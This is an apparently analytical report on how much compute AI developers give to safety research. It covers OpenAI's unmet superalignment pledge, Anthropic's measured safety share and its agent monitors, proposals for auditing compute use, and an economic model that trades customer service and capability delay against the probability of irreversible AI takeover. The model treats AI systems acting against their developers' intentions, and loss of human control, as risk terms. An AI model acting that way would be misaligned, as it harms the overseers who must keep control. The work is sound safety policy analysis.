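The best-known pledge dates from 5 July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In an early version of the plan to use AI to make AI safe, the team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the compute it had obtained so far, to be used over those four years.

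OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company acquired more chips. It is unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also gave no schedule. A person familiar with the team told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that its members never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous…*).

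These readings differ widely for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI's compute doubled every year after the announcement. A fifth of the July 2023 amount, in constant use, would start at 20% of the company's compute, fall to 10% after one year and reach just over 1% after four. Over those four years, it would total 3.7% of all the compute OpenAI used. If the pledge meant using 5% of the July 2023 amount each year, the total would be 0.9%.

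In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the roughly 25-person team, just after Sutskever and Leike left. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had never kept its promise. The ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, gave the team far less than 20%, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources all said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That is the smallest total the 20% could refer to, so the company's later growth can't explain the shortfall.

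The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the same kind of problem that Anthropic gave to its agents in April 2026, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back more ambitious projects. Five sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Sutskever had apparently been the only member with enough influence to get it more compute.

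All these people spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account of a shortage, though not any particular figure.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In the summer of 2024, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than a single team, and that it was still upholding it.

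The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. However, it dedicated the compute specifically to aligning superintelligence, and described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current products as additional to the new team's work. If OpenAI counts all of that work towards the 20%, the pledge becomes much easier to keep. The reply to the senators also changed the period from four years to an unspecified length.

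OpenAI's priorities had changed in the same direction. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn summarized as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

An 18-month New Yorker investigation later found that the team received 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's short summary of the article, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI dissolved the team in the first of the pledge's four years, although a share that low would have been consistent with leaving most of the compute until the fourth. The figure doesn't include what OpenAI spent on safety outside that team. Because the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI can still argue that it has not broken the pledge as it now interprets it.

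### A call for one third

Some leading researchers have asked for much more. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

For the company in the opening example, a third of the research budget would be about $1.3 billion, four times what it spends on safety. The company could divide that money between staff and compute as it chose. If it kept the same safety staff, it would have to give safety 39% of its research compute to reach a third of the budget. In the extreme case where all its researchers moved to safety, 11% would be enough. "Ethical use" also covers more than safety research, so a company could meet the target while spending less than a third of its research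 budget on safety.

### Anthropic's measured share

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes the company's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads.

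The estimate covers only one week, so a large training run in that week would have lowered the safety share even if the safety teams did as much work as usual. Gan also notes that the estimate depends on best-effort labels, which means staff or software decided which jobs were safety work without a full accounting system.

Anthropic warns that the figure does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This is a fair point while people do much of the work, since a safety researcher who spends a week reading transcripts contributes a lot of labour and almost no compute. The point will weaken as copies of AI researchers replace people, because all of the copies' work runs on compute.

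The same data give a first indication of how Anthropic divides AI labour. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of research and development compute that week. Safety work received about 12% of that AI-driven compute, too. If both figures are right, AI researchers working on safety used only about 1.4% of Anthropic's research and development compute. But that was nearly a quarter of all safety compute, whereas AI-driven work used about 11% of the compute for everything else.

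### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 helps convert the 6% into a share of all compute. Gan reports that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in that half-year, went to research, model development, internal use and people who use Claude for free.

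If research and development took 73% of all compute, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4%. If free users and other internal work left only half for research and development, it would be 3%. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so these shares correspond to roughly $170–240 million a quarter. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's split of computing time to three months of spending.

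Total spending matters as well as safety's share of it. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion. If safety's share stayed constant, spending on both safety compute and capability compute also quadrupled.

Anthropic may find it hard to be much more precise, because it describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans and assesses as a whole rather than by individual workload. It also says it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up. Such delays can cost a company a great deal without using any safety compute.

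The estimates Gan cites for OpenAI do not separate safety from the rest of research and development, which they put at about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a developer with those proportions had given safety a steady 6% of its research and development compute, safety's share of its total compute would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%. The developer would have looked less committed to safety only because it had more customers to serve.

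### What counts as safety work

Reported shares also depend on what a company counts as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish their use of compute, for example every two weeks, with outside auditors to check it. They illustrate the idea with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
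| Other research and development | 4% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The "other" research uses 4% of all compute and 6% of research and development compute. A company that also counted its misuse checks as safety could report using 8% of all compute for safety instead of 4%.

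Monitoring AI agents protects people, but it produces no new knowledge about how to make the next model safe. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitor for its own AI agents covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them, IT之家 reports. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people review about 50 of them. As companies use more agents, monitoring them will take more compute. If companies count this as safety work, the share of their compute that goes to safety could rise without any extra safety research.

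Dean and Larsen, by contrast, count a project as capabilities work if it makes AI at all more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. By that standard, the early research on learning from human feedback would have been capabilities work. A company's own count of its safety research will therefore usually be higher than an auditor's count of research that doesn't improve capabilities.

Small shares are also hard to verify. Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could find ways around their basic method, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the invented company's 4% for other research. An audit that accurate could confirm that a company had moved a third of its compute out of capabilities research, but could not distinguish a safety share of 2% from one of 6%.

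Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start by estimating headcount and the division of compute from public sources. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide a developer that spent almost nothing on safety.

### Commitments for crunch time

All these figures describe the present or the recent past, but the plan to use AI to make AI safe depends on what companies will do once AI has automated most of their research. Cotra complained in October 2025 that companies had not said what fraction of their AI labour, or even of their human labour, would then go to safety.

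Some company publications since then deal more with monitoring than with the division of labour. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, overseen by internal teams, independent auditors and a board committee. But the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for using the time gained from slower development for safety research, but this doesn't settle what share of the work should go to safety. Anthropic expects its published figures to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace, and it plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor them. This expectation is not a commitment, but regular figures would at least show whether the shift happened.

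Anthropic reportedly gave safety 12% of its AI-driven compute, which looks much better than the future Cotra fears, in which a company gives safety perhaps 0.1% of its AI labour. However, the 12% figure covers only one company in one week, when Claude led only about a quarter of the research. Competitive pressure will be stronger when AI labour can speed up the next model much more than it can now.

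In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said she hoped companies would raise safety's share of their internal AI use steadily as the AIs improved, because large companies are bad at sudden changes. A company that started at 12% and doubled the share every six months would reach 48% in a year. She would also like companies to report separately how much human labour, internal AI use and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) goes to safety and how much to capabilities. Wiblin, her interviewer, worried that a company without such preparation might spend a short crunch time debating whether to redirect its labour.

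OpenAI's experience suggests that a useful commitment would have to give safety a share of the company's compute as it grows, because a share of today's compute would soon become trivial. It would also need a schedule and a starting point that outsiders can recognise. For example, a company could promise safety 30% of the compute that runs its AI researchers in every quarter after AI leads half of its research tasks. Anthropic already publishes a similar measure of AI's contribution to its research, though its own models help produce the ratings. An outside evaluator would have to confirm such ratings, because a company could delay its commitment by rating its AI's contribution low.

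### Buying AI labour from outside

Foundations might add to safety work without waiting for the companies to redirect their labour. When Cotra gave the interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid salaries for people doing research, policy analysis and similar work. She thinks that within a few years AIs may do this work better than most of the people the grants support, and that most of the money should then go to running AIs, either by paying a developer for access to its models or by renting chips. The funder could keep billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly when crunch time began.

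The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment cost about $22 an hour, so $1 billion would pay for about 45 million agent-hours at that rate. That compares with 29 million researcher-hours over 18 months in the earlier example of a developer with a 5% safety share, though an agent-hour may be worth much less than an hour of a skilled researcher's time. By the estimate above, Anthropic would spend about $1 billion on safety compute in 12 to 18 months.

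The price of compute could rise steeply in crunch time, when the same chips could train a stronger model. If it rose tenfold, $1 billion would buy only 4.5 million agent-hours. Cotra suggests that a foundation hedge by investing in Nvidia or other companies whose shares should rise with the price of compute. The hedge works only to the extent that the shares keep up with that price. If they tripled while the price rose tenfold, the foundation could buy 30% as much compute as before.

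A foundation could also own chips, rent them out until the last stage before highly capable AI, and then take them back for safety work. It would still need a developer's permission to run the latest models on them.

That permission may be harder to get, because developers might not sell access to their best models at any price. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its strongest system for its own research and sell one only slightly better than its competitors' products. Cotra expects that in the first part of crunch time, a buyer with enough money should be able to get good AI labour, because the leading companies will probably be within about a month of one another and investors will want revenue. She is much less sure about the later part. If AI progress keeps accelerating, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability, and the leader has less reason to sell.

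Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available, and it has already limited the initial availability of some models for safety reasons. An outside safety group could therefore lose access at an important moment even if the developer had good intentions. A developer could make an exception for such groups, but a foundation would do better to negotiate one before crunch time begins.

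The foundation would also have to prepare itself. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually proposed a grant and then had to convince up to four layers of managers. Cotra doubts that this process would suit a decision to spend $1 billion on one kind of automated research. Donors may also hesitate because they could spend their whole endowment on what turns out to be a false alarm. For now, she advises the funder to test repeatedly which of its projects AI can do, track spending on AI labour separately, and check whether it is growing as fast as AI's abilities.

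When a foundation pays to run a company's model for alignment research, the company's safety share would probably not include that work, because Dean and Larsen's categories would count it as serving customers. How much the purchase adds to safety depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the chips. If they would have served another customer, the purchase adds safety research without slowing capabilities, but if the company would have used them for its own research, the purchase also delays its next model.

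## A formal model of the best safety share and who should pay for it

When a developer gives safety research more compute, that compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that compares these two sources. It follows one developer through the takeoff period, while a regulator decides how the developer divides its compute. The regulator tries to make an irreversible loss of human control over AI as unlikely as possible, but it also limits how much customers can lose and how late any advance can arrive. The model includes rival developers only as the reason for that time limit.

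### How the model works

The developer divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), and the three shares sum to one:

$$x + s + i = 1$$

If nobody intervenes, the developer keeps the shares at 50%, 5% and 45% throughout. Gan calls this "full speed" and compares every other split with it.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, at a pace of

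$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \varphi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

*K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *xK* is the amount capability research uses. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to that amount. Its baseline value is one half, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. The term φ(*F*) is how productive research is with models of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster.

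If the developer halved its research share, for example, it would reach the end of the takeoff period in month 22.1 instead of month 18, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute weren't growing. It is shorter because a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each level of capability.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at a rate of

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\,y(s)$$

The model measures knowledge, *S*, by the danger it removes. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in *S* halves all later danger. The constant σ is the knowledge gained in a month at the usual 5% safety share, and *y*(*s*) adjusts this for other shares.

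The danger in any month, λ, has two parts, and knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The state part, *h*, comes from having a model of a given capability in use, since every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The step part, *k*, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds state danger, because the developer spends longer at each level, but it adds no step danger. Slowing down helps only if safety research done in the extra months reduces danger by more than those months add.

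The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative danger, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a cumulative danger of 1.386 gives a 75% probability.

Customers receive services that grow with the square root of their compute, multiplied by the quality of the models:

$$\text{services per month} = \sqrt{\text{quality} \times i \times K}$$

Model quality also rises tenfold over the period. Services scale with the square root of compute, so customers who lose three quarters of their compute lose only half of their services. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, or about 2.1 months' worth. It also requires every level of capability to arrive within 12 months of its full-speed date.

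### The judgments behind the numbers

Most of the figures for danger come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026. Under one proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. In the example, assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The example's cap would reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month.

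The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and that it gives these figures "for the sake of example". Gan also treats them as a scenario, not estimates. The 12-month limit on delay comes from the AI Futures Project too. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods.

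Gan assumed most of the other inputs. Half of the danger at full speed is state danger, and three quarters of it arises in the second half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in the last three months.

The model's 5% safety share is a share of all compute. Gan compares it with the 6% that EconoTimes reported for Anthropic, but that was a share of research and development compute only. At full speed in the model, 55% of all compute goes to research, including the 5% for safety. Safety therefore gets about 9% of research compute, which is more than the 6% reported for Anthropic.

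The productivity of safety research, σ, has to be inferred from the two risk figures. Gan (2026) explains the fit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper on the same model. It treats the cap on risk as a 12-month pause at the start of the period, with safety research continuing at its usual share and no growth in compute. For the probability to fall from 75% to 40%, cumulative danger has to fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous, so a year of safety research must reduce the remaining danger from 1.386 to 0.493, or about 36% of its original level. Each month of research must therefore remove 8.3% of all later danger.

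This is the least secure step in the calibration. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The regime that the AI Futures Project describes would let companies advance when they could show it was safe, reward them for choosing safer designs, and encourage them to withdraw a misaligned model, so it is not a pause. If some of the fall to 40% comes from those measures, a year of ordinary safety research achieves less than it does in the model. The AI Futures Project also argues that extra time is worth most late in takeoff, when more capable AIs can help with alignment, whereas the pause in the model comes at the very beginning. Gan acknowledges that the mapping is a choice and that it makes safety research productive.

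### What a larger safety share buys

The learning formula has two halves:

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying models it has already released. The second half grows with the square root of the safety share. The table applies the formula using the fitted productivity.

| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning | Later danger removed each month | Later danger left after a year |
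|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4% | 60% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8% | 36% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 10% | 29% |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 11% | 25% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 12% | 21% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21% | 6% |

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. After one year, later danger falls to 29% of its original level, compared with 36% at a 5% share. A second year at 5% would reduce it to 13%. In this model, an extra year therefore reduces danger much more than doubling the safety share does, which is the main argument for slowing capability research as well as funding more safety work.

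### The best constant split

Suppose the regulator sets one split for the whole period and takes all the extra safety compute from customers. Customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, and capability research keeps its 50%. Because services scale with the square root of compute, this 22% cut in customers' compute reduces their services by only 11.5%.

At this split, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. Safety research progresses 1.36 times as fast, so by the end of the 18 months, when the danger is greatest, the monthly danger is 43% lower than at full speed. The reduction is smaller earlier on, so cumulative danger over the whole period is 38% lower.

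With a fixed research share, the 14.8% figure follows directly from the 11.5% limit on lost services, and the danger equations don't affect it. A regulator who let customers lose more would get a higher safety share and a lower risk. The model can't determine how much they should lose, because it has no exchange rate between services and the risk of catastrophe. The danger equations do help determine whether some of the compute should come from capability research instead of services.

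### Taking compute from customers or from research

If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, every advance still arrives on its usual date. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but the whole takeoff slows down. Safety research gets the same extra compute either way, but in the second case it also gets more time before each new level of capability, while people spend longer exposed to the models already in use.

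Gan compares taking one more percentage point for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, starting from the split of 50%, 14.8% and 35.2%. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. This removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers, because the benefit of the extra learning time is more than five times the harm from the extra exposure.

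It may also hurt customers more, because they get each model improvement later and wait longer for the takeoff period to end. Once it ends, the developer no longer needs compute for capability research, so it may be able to give those chips to customers. How much customers lose by waiting depends on how many of the chips they could use.

The model has two extreme cases. In one, customers can use all of the freed compute at once, so their share jumps to 95% and safety keeps 5%. In the other, they can use none of it, so their share stays at 45%. The table shows the effect of one percentage point in each case, with services given as a percentage of the total customers would get during a full-speed takeoff.

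| Source of one more point for safety | Cut in cumulative danger | Services lost | Danger removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 95% | 0.041 | 2.1% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers later get 45% | 0.041 | 1.2% | 0.035 |

Taking compute for safety work from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers can use all the freed compute, but the reverse is true if they can use none of it.

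The threshold between these cases follows from the 25% advantage. Taking a point from customers reduces services by 1.26%, so taking it from capability research is better as long as that reduces services by less than about 1.57%. Later improvements in the models account for 0.95% of that, which leaves 0.62% for the delay in finishing. During the 0.11 months of delay, the unfinished developer still supplies customers with services worth about 1.8% of the total. Capability research is therefore the better source as long as a finished developer would supply at most about 34% more than an unfinished one (0.62 divided by 1.8).

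Services grow with the square root of compute, so supplying 34% more of them takes a share of compute about 1.8 times as large. That would raise customers' share from 35.2% before completion to 63.5%. If their share after completion would be higher than 63.5%, the extra safety compute should come from customers' share. If their share would be lower, at least some of the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

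The truth probably lies between the extremes. Anthropic's pooled compute and unmet demand suggest that customers could use much more compute. But in its stock-market filing, as cited by Gan, Anthropic warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs if they change. Chips installed for training might not be ideal for serving customers.

If customers can use at most 45% of the compute, the best constant split gives 40.7% to capability research and 14.3% to safety. The takeoff period then ends 1.2 months late, and the risk is 54.8%, compared with 57.7% if the compute for safety comes only from customers. At this budget, the source of the compute changes the risk by less than three percentage points, while raising the safety share changes it by 17.

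How quickly customers can take up the freed chips also matters. If they need 6 to 24 months after completion, delay becomes more expensive, because finishing late postpones the whole expansion. But if their ability to use compute grows over time regardless of when the developer finishes, finishing early would bring them little. If they could not use all of the compute until at least 53.5 months after the start, capability research would become the cheaper source, although cutting it would lower the risk by only about a tenth of a point in the cases that Gan tried.

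### What happens when customers can give up more

The case for cutting capability research gets stronger as the limit on lost services rises. Customers who have already given up a lot of compute value the rest more, so losing each further point harms them more. The harm from slowing capability research doesn't rise in the same way.

| Services customers may lose | Safety share if only customers pay | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research can also be cut and customers later get 95% | Risk if research can also be cut and customers later get 45% |
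|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 40.8% | 34.1% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 20.0% |

Once customers can lose more than 30.2% of their services, taking the next unit of compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. In the last row, taking all the compute for safety from customers would leave them only 4.3% of total compute. The best constant split would instead cut capability research to 37.7%, or to 20.1% if customers could not use the freed compute.

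These splits stay the same throughout the takeoff period. A developer could lower the risk further by doing more of the safety work early.

### When the answer changes

The 63.5% threshold depends on how much delay results from taking a percentage point of compute from capability research. A developer that spends most of its compute on research loses little time. If capability research has more than 64% of all compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from there, no matter how many of the freed chips customers could use. If it has less than 42%, the compute should come from serving customers, even if they can't use any of the freed chips.

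OpenAI's estimated research share was above the upper limit of 64% in 2024 and below it in 2025, when Anthropic's was about 60%. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that Anthropic should now get extra compute for safety by slowing capability research, and adds that the company already appears to sell customers less compute than they would buy. Gan's conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the 73% covers more than capability research, which could still be below 64%.

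The exponent ε, which measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute, also affects where the compute for safety should come from. It should come from capability research if ε is below 0.31, because losing compute would then delay that research only a little, and from customers if ε is above 0.85. Greenblatt's exponents for labour (0.55) and experiment compute (0.45) would give an ε of about 0.73 if all researchers ran on chips and effective labour grew with the square root of the number working in parallel. Because 0.73 is between the two limits, the answer would still depend on how much compute customers could use after completion, but the threshold would be lower than 63.5%.

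The result depends even more on how quickly services are assumed to level off as customers get more compute. With a fourth root instead of the square root, the best split would cut capability research to 37.9% even if customers could use all the freed chips. If services rose in direct proportion to compute, the compute for safety should come from customers in both extreme cases. Gan considers the square root a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. He also cites evidence that a 1% fall in the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, increases their use by just over 1% in the short run. Taken at face value, this means that extra compute becomes less valuable to customers much faster than with the square root, and that the compute for safety should come from capability research. But customers may respond more strongly over longer periods as they find new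 uses for cheap AI.

Both kinds of evidence therefore lean towards taking compute from capability research, although the baseline with full use of freed chips favours taking it from customers. Other inputs matter much less. For example, the threshold is 60.6% for a 9-month takeoff and 60.9% for a 36-month one, because two effects roughly offset each other. In a longer takeoff, each cut in research causes a longer delay, but customers also go without the compute for longer.

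### How much learning needs compute

The threshold and the benefit of a larger safety share both depend on the assumption that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The threshold would be 75.2% if three quarters needed none, and 116% if nine tenths needed none. At 116%, the extra compute for safety should always come from capability research. That compute would achieve very little, but slowing capability research would still allow more time for the learning that needs no dedicated compute.

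The effect on risk is larger. The model's equations imply that a 14.8% safety share would reduce the risk to about 42%, instead of 57.7%, if all learning needed dedicated compute, but only to about 72% if nine tenths of learning needed none. This assumption makes a difference of about 30 percentage points, far more than who pays at this budget.

IT之家 reported Anthropic's point that safety research needs relatively little compute, which supports assuming that a large part of this research needs no compute for now. That part should shrink as copies of AI researchers replace human researchers, which would make a larger safety share more valuable than in the baseline.

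### Whether the amount of compute matters

In the learning formula, a developer with a 5% safety share learns at the same rate at the end of the 18-month takeoff period as at the beginning, even though its total compute, and therefore the compute it devotes to safety, grows eightfold. The baseline assumes that safety research benefits from neither the extra compute nor better AI researchers.

Capability research benefits from both, and by the end of the period it is 28 times as fast as at the start. Better models account for a factor of ten in that speedup but don't make safety research any faster, so the speedup ratio is 0.1. This assumption is probably too pessimistic about safety research, which resembles other machine-learning work in many ways. But removing 8.3% of a powerful model's danger may be harder than removing 8.3% of a weak one's, so even a constant rate of learning could require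 better research.

Gan tests how much such assumptions matter by varying the safety technology while keeping the same level of danger before any safety knowledge. The table compares full speed with a split of 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers.

| Version of the model | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
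| Safety research half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Amount of safety compute matters, not just the share | 59% | 35% |
| A quarter of the final state danger continues after takeoff | 96% | 85% |
| All of the final state danger continues after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.3% |

In a version of the model where the amount of compute matters, the larger safety share lowers the risk by 24 points instead of 17. This version assumes that the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the total supply.

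The results are much worse if safety research is less productive than the calibration implies, and low productivity can also reverse the case for slowing down. Below about 16% of the fitted productivity, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes less danger than taking it from customers, because the extra exposure adds more danger than the extra learning removes. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds danger. In one such case, Gan finds that holding capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches takeoff to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

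A regulator who must choose a split before knowing which version of the model is true loses very little at the main budget. A split chosen in advance is within 0.15 points of the best constant split in every version where safety work does not also advance capabilities. The limit on lost services largely determines the split, whatever safety research achieves.

A regulator's ignorance does more harm when safety and capabilities research overlap. Suppose each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research compute. Moving compute to safety then brings better models sooner, so customers lose less and the regulator can set a larger safety share within the same limit. When customers can use all the freed chips, a regulator who knew about the overlap could lower the risk by another 5.4 points.

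### Whether the danger ends with the takeoff period

The baseline counts no danger after top-expert-dominating AI arrives. Gan follows the AI Futures Project's reasoning that an AI this capable could help align its successors if it were still under control. But superintelligence might follow soon afterwards, and its development could be the most dangerous part. The last two rows of the table show how heavily the low risk figures depend on assuming no later danger. If all of the final model's state danger continued and only ordinary safety research reduced it, catastrophe would be almost certain with either split.

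Continuing danger hardly affects whether the compute for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. It raises the threshold from 63.5% to at most 66.2%, because cutting capability research instead of customers' compute increases knowledge by the end of takeoff about as much as it reduces danger during takeoff.

The model also counts all later services in full, even though people may have lost control of AI by then. At the best constant split, they have lost control by completion in 57.7% of cases. Customers in those cases would presumably not get the expansion that makes finishing early so valuable. If the model counted services only while people remained in control, finishing late would probably lose less value, and the case for cutting capability research would be stronger.

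### If the danger is lower

Many people would consider 75% far too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Gan therefore repeats the analysis with 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The 12-month pause then reduces the risk to 10%, the same proportional cut in cumulative danger as before. The analysis also includes figures of 5% to 10%, the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers.

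| Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.8% for safety | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.7% | 17.3 |
| 25% | 16.3% | 8.7 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |

The threshold stays at 63.5% throughout, because lowering all the danger by the same factor reduces the benefit of both sources equally. People who disagree about the size of the danger can still agree about who should pay. They may well disagree about how much to spend, since customers give up 11.5% of their services in every row, but the resulting reduction in risk is about nine times as large in the first row as in the last.

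## Whether to spend safety labour early or late in the period

A developer could devote the same share of its AI labour to safety throughout takeoff, both while its models are fairly harmless and when they are most dangerous. It could instead do most of its safety work early or late. Early work does better in Gan's model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project argued that time late in takeoff is worth more, because AIs will by then be much better at alignment research.

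### What early spending gains

In Gan's main case, a constant safety share of 14.8% of all compute cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best two-stage schedule cuts it to 52.1%, though customers lose the same amount of services in total and every model still arrives on its usual date. This schedule gives safety 25.8% of compute until the developer has covered 30% of the capability range, then 5%. A twelve-stage schedule cuts the risk to 51.0%. It starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers the share in steps, reaching 5% halfway through the range.

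These schedules spend safety labour later than their descriptions suggest. Capability rises slowly at first, so the developer takes about 12 of the 18 months to cover the first 30% of the range, and the two-stage schedule gives safety the larger share throughout that time. It still uses about 5% less safety compute in total than the constant split, because the developer has far more chips in the last six months, when safety's share is smaller. The date of the switch has little effect on the risk, which is still just under 54% if the developer switches after six months or after 15.

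In the model, safety labour is better spent early, for two reasons. Safety knowledge reduces all the danger still to come, so work done at the start helps for the whole period. Customers also lose less if the developer moves their compute to safety early, when one percentage point of compute is a small number of chips running weaker AI models. By month 12, the developer has four times as much compute and its AI models are twice as good, so customers lose about 2.8 times as much in services for each point taken from them.

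The effect on customers matters more. At full speed, 88% of the danger is still to come at month 12, so safety work done then protects against nearly as much danger as work done at the start.

### How much smarter AIs would have to help

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for valuing time late in takeoff. Going too fast is riskier then, and smarter AIs make each month more useful for both governance and alignment. The first reason alone does not favour doing safety work late. If most of the danger comes late, a developer that postpones its safety work loses little protection but gains none, so postponing helps only if the work would be better when done later.

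The case for early spending holds in Gan's baseline because better AIs never make safety research more productive there. It can fail only if this productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period and is growing faster than 5.5% a month at the time. The first figure is the factor by which better models improve customers' services over the period, and the second is roughly the rate at which extra compute improves them. Even if both conditions are met, early spending may still be better, because the danger left to prevent keeps shrinking.

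The baseline also assumes that only safety's share of compute matters. If the absolute amount matters too, late work benefits from the chips the developer has added by then.

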